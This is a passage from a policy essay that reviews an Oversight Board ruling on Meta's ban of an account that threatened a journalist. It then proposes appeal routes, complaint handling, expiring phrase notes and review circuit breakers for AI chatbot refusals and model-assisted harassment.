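Two of the posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. One of these also compared politicians to autocrats, and the other had no intelligible content apart from the threat. A third post used a sexual slur against the same journalist and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. A fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The fifth showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transportation, said they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

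The journalist told the Board that the man behind the account had a history of violence, had stalked her offline and had prompted a barrage of threats from his followers. She got Meta to act only because she knew people who worked there. After her first complaint, Meta removed the post with the sexual slur and gave the account a strike, a recorded violation that counts toward penalties. Meta identified the two threats and banned the account only after her second complaint. It also disabled the man's other accounts, two of which had targeted her.

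The Board upheld the ban because of the two bullseye posts. It read them as credible threats to shoot the journalist and as encouragement for others to do so, and found no sign that they were figurative. A picture conveyed the threat, as with the bloodied portrait in Peru.

The Board gave less weight to the man's other violations. Meta had restricted his account ten times in the previous year, and the account was close to, but still below, the number of strikes that leads to automatic removal. The Board called this history "relevant, albeit not dispositive". Warnings had failed, so a lesser penalty was less likely to protect the journalist. The history therefore helped justify a permanent ban for the threats, but the Board did not hold that it would have been enough without them.

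This is a sensible way to use someone's record. A record can help a reviewer choose a penalty for a clear violation, but it is a poor reason to penalize someone without one. Outsiders will find part of the Board's reasoning hard to check, though, because the Board relied on details from the journalist that it kept confidential for her safety.

The Board was much more critical of the system around the ban. Meta can ban an account for a single egregious violation or for accumulated strikes, and users have to consult several pages to understand the rules. A 30-day restriction on posting follows five strikes according to one page and ten according to another. Meta doesn't publish all the restrictions it applies to Instagram accounts. It told the Board that the only restriction it uses there before a ban is to block live broadcasting, a feature that many people never use. Seven of this account's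 ten restrictions lasted 30 days each, but the man could still post throughout.

Meta also had no clear framework for deciding which safety risks justify an immediate ban. The Board wanted more detailed criteria that still let reviewers consider context, and a long suspension as an option between the ordinary strikes and a ban. It thought Meta's delay had kept the journalist in danger for longer and deprived the account holder of chances to learn that he had broken the rules and to change his behavior.

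The Board's remarks on appeals and automation draw instead on comments from more than 750 people, many of them users who had lost their own accounts. Some said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, and others that it had rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without human involvement. The Board treated these reports as anecdotal, and it didn't find that Meta had mishandled an appeal in the journalist's case.

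The Board responded with principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations. It said companies should let users explain an appeal in writing, tell them what part automation played in a decision, and prioritize human review in borderline cases. It also observed that appeals are ineffective if companies send the same information through the same automated process and expect a different result.

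The Board also proposed that platforms share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. The idea has some appeal because the banned man was still posting elsewhere, though to a much smaller audience. But a shared list would spread mistakes, much as Meta's image bank did with the Colombian cartoon, and a person wrongly listed by one company might have to appeal to several. Any such program would need to send out corrections as quickly as it sends out accusations.

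### What a refused user can do

An AI model's refusal usually does less harm than the loss of a post or an account, because the user can immediately rephrase the request. A novelist who is refused forty hostile messages can explain that the recipient is a fictional character. The model can take this into account within seconds, whereas an appeal to Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average.

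However, rephrasing has drawbacks as an appeal. It favors people who write well and know how these systems behave, and dishonest users learn from it which explanations work. It also leaves the original decision uncorrected, so the next novelist has to go through the same exchange. When a user resends the same words, the same model evaluates the same information, which is the kind of appeal the Board considered ineffective.

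Developers offer other useful ways to complain, but none works like an appeal against a refusal. ChatGPT and Claude both have buttons for marking an answer as bad, and OpenAI and Anthropic both accept reports of harmful output and appeals against account suspensions.

| Route | Who can use it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the request | The user | No record that the first refusal was wrong, and no independent judgment |
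| Mark the answer as bad | The user | Normally no reply and no new decision on the request |
| Appeal a suspension | The account holder | No outside body like the Oversight Board to review the result; no help with an ordinary refusal |
| Report harmful output | Anyone who has the text | The target seldom knows which model wrote it, or whether any model did |

A developer could improve the feedback button by copying Meta's context option. A user who disagrees with a refusal could choose "I received this message", "this is fiction", "I'm quoting it to criticize it" or "I'm studying it", and add a sentence. People who know how the phrase is used and did not train the model would then review a random sample of these complaints and of the refusals that drew no complaint. The developer could learn from this sample, without anyone reviewing every complaint, that the model is refusing reporters who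 ask about threats.

Account suspensions need a stricter process because they harm the user much more. A refusal shouldn't count as a strike by itself. Suppose a moderator asks a model to classify 200 abusive comments a month, and the model wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests. The moderator will get about ten refusals a month for doing an ordinary job. A system that suspended people after ten refusals would suspend this moderator in about a month because of the model's mistakes. A developer should count only requests that a reviewer has confirmed as harassment, and show the user which ones they were.

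Suspending someone after a single request is still sometimes justified. A user who uploads a reporter's photo, asks for a bullseye over her face and says he wants her to be afraid has left little doubt about his purpose. When a user's record consists of twenty jokes with a notorious emoji, the purpose is less clear, and the developer should check whom the jokes were about before doing anything.

### The person who never sees the request

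The journalist in the Instagram case could at least see the posts about her and who had published them. A reporter who receives forty replies written by a model sees only the replies. She can report them to the platform, but she has no practical way to tell the developer that its model made a mistake.

Everyone who gets a refusal knows about it, and some will complain, but almost nobody who is harassed with a model's help knows enough to complain to the developer. If a developer adjusts its rules only in response to complaints, it will keep correcting needless refusals but rarely correct missed harassment, and the model will gradually become too permissive. Regularly checking fulfilled requests can compensate for this.

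Developers could also let targets submit messages they have received. An investigator could search recent conversations for the same text and review any account that produced it. The developer would not have to tell the target who the user was, and should not do so merely because the texts match, since a false complaint could then expose someone's private conversations. The developer could confirm that it had investigated and, where someone faces a serious threat, work with the police.

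Such a search would often fail. A harasser can edit the text, the developer may have deleted the conversation, and the company that released an open-weight model has no record of what people do with it on their own computers. A short phrase like "learn to code" would also match thousands of innocent conversations. The search would work best on a batch of distinctive messages, which is also where the model's help mattered most.

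Platforms are better placed to begin these investigations. If moderators find two hundred replies to one journalist from apparently unrelated accounts, they can send the whole set to the developers whose models might have written them. The journalist would then have to make only one report, and wouldn't need to know which model was involved or have a contact at the company.

### How meanings change

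A decision may need correcting because it was wrong from the start or because the phrase's meaning has since changed. "Learn to code" was a slogan for years before it became a taunt, and it remained a slogan for people who had never heard about the layoffs.

In 2017, 4chan users started a hoax to persuade the public that the OK hand gesture was a white supremacist sign. Some white supremacists then adopted it in earnest. In 2019 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that tracks antisemitism and extremism, added the gesture to its database of hate symbols, while cautioning that most people still used it to mean that something was fine. A moderator who banned the gesture in 2017 would have done what the hoaxers wanted, but by 2019 the hoax was no longer a good reason to dismiss every hostile use.

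Meanings can also soften. Many gay people now use "queer" to describe themselves, although it was once mainly an insult and some people still use it as one. The same word may be a slur in one country and a surname in another. A list that records only the word can't represent these differences, and reviewing the list won't help unless the reviewers check how people currently use each entry. Otherwise a mistake like Meta's listing of "tugeges" can go unnoticed.

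A developer may want written notes on phrases even if its policy doesn't depend on them. Models miss coded phrases newer than their training data, and people who label test answers need to know what a phrase can mean. The notes should describe what to look for, but the decision should be based on the rules about request type, target and purpose. The table shows what an entry might contain.

| Field | Example for "learn to code" |
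|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Career advice; a slogan for teaching programming |
| Hostile use | A taunt to people who have just lost their jobs, especially journalists |
| Language and region | English, mainly in the United States |
| Evidence and its date | Replies to laid-off reporters in January 2019, some of them sent with threats |
| Reasons to look more closely | A real recipient, a recent layoff, a request for many versions |
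| What the entry does not justify | Refusing to explain, translate or quote the phrase |
| Next review | Within a year, or immediately after large layoffs in the news |

The evidence should come from a random sample, so it includes harmless uses as well as hostile ones. If 3 of 200 recent uses are hostile, the true share is probably between about 0.3% and 4%, and a general restriction would mostly affect innocent people. The share may be far higher among messages to reporters on the day of a layoff, so the reviewer should sample those separately.

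Each entry should also have an expiry date, after which it stops affecting the model's answers unless somebody renews it with recent evidence. Otherwise entries will accumulate, because adding one seems cautious and nobody wants to be blamed for deleting one. A new meme might need renewal after three months and an established neo-Nazi code after two years. An expired entry should stay in an archive so the model can still explain what a phrase meant in 2019 to someone reading an old article.

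### A review cycle

Scheduled reviews are too slow for a phrase that becomes a taunt overnight. Meta's changes after the Colombian case offer a partial model, although they concern images. *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which some Meta teams had adopted by 2023. It pauses enforcement against a group of matching images once a small number of appeals have succeeded and the ratio of successes to failures is high enough. For some established image banks, staff also pull out images with a high rate of appeal within 48 hours for possible review.

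Suppose the breaker trips after ten successful appeals, provided at least half of all decided appeals have succeeded. At a 98% success rate, the cartoon would have tripped it after about ten appeals instead of staying in the bank through 215. Meta didn't commit to one standard for all its banks, and it refused to publish their error rates, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system would mislead people. It could address that concern by explaining the figures, which outsiders need to tell whether the breaker works.

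A developer could adapt the idea to its notes on phrases as follows.

1. Watch for signals every day. These include a jump in refusals involving one phrase, a group of refusals that reviewers have found needless, confirmed harassment that the model helped with, a sudden rise in requests naming the same person, and news such as layoffs, an attack or an election.
2. Give every alert to a named person with a deadline. Meta's software noticed the problem with the cartoon, but for a month nobody acted on it.
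3. Pause an entry that is causing needless refusals while the review takes place. The model then falls back on the general rules, so it would still decline to write forty replies to a laid-off reporter.
4. Collect a fresh sample of uses from the relevant region, and ask native speakers and people whom the phrase has targeted to interpret it.
5. Keep, narrow, rewrite or retire the entry, and record the reason and date.
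6. Run the test set again, and undo any penalties that users received because of the old entry.

Daily monitoring matters because averages can hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals very briefly in late 2025, though the company's error rate was otherwise steady. Similarly, a phrase can cause most of its needless refusals, or most of its harm, in two days of a quarter.

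Organized groups will try to exploit any system that responds to complaints. People got a journalist suspended over "die on this hill" by reporting her in large numbers, and a similar group could try to have an opponent's slogan listed as hateful. It could submit hundreds of reports and cite hostile examples that it had posted itself. Harassers could also use the feedback button to send large numbers of complaints about refusals, hoping to get a genuine code removed from the notes.

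Both attacks depend on the developer counting complaints. Reports should only start a review, and the circuit breaker should count only refusals that a reviewer has found wrong. The reviewer should also check when the hostile examples appeared and who posted them. If nearly all of them date from the week of the complaints and come from a few new accounts, they are evidence about the people complaining rather than about the phrase. If targets were receiving the phrase with threats months earlier, from people with no connection to the campaign, the complaint may be right even though somebody organized it.
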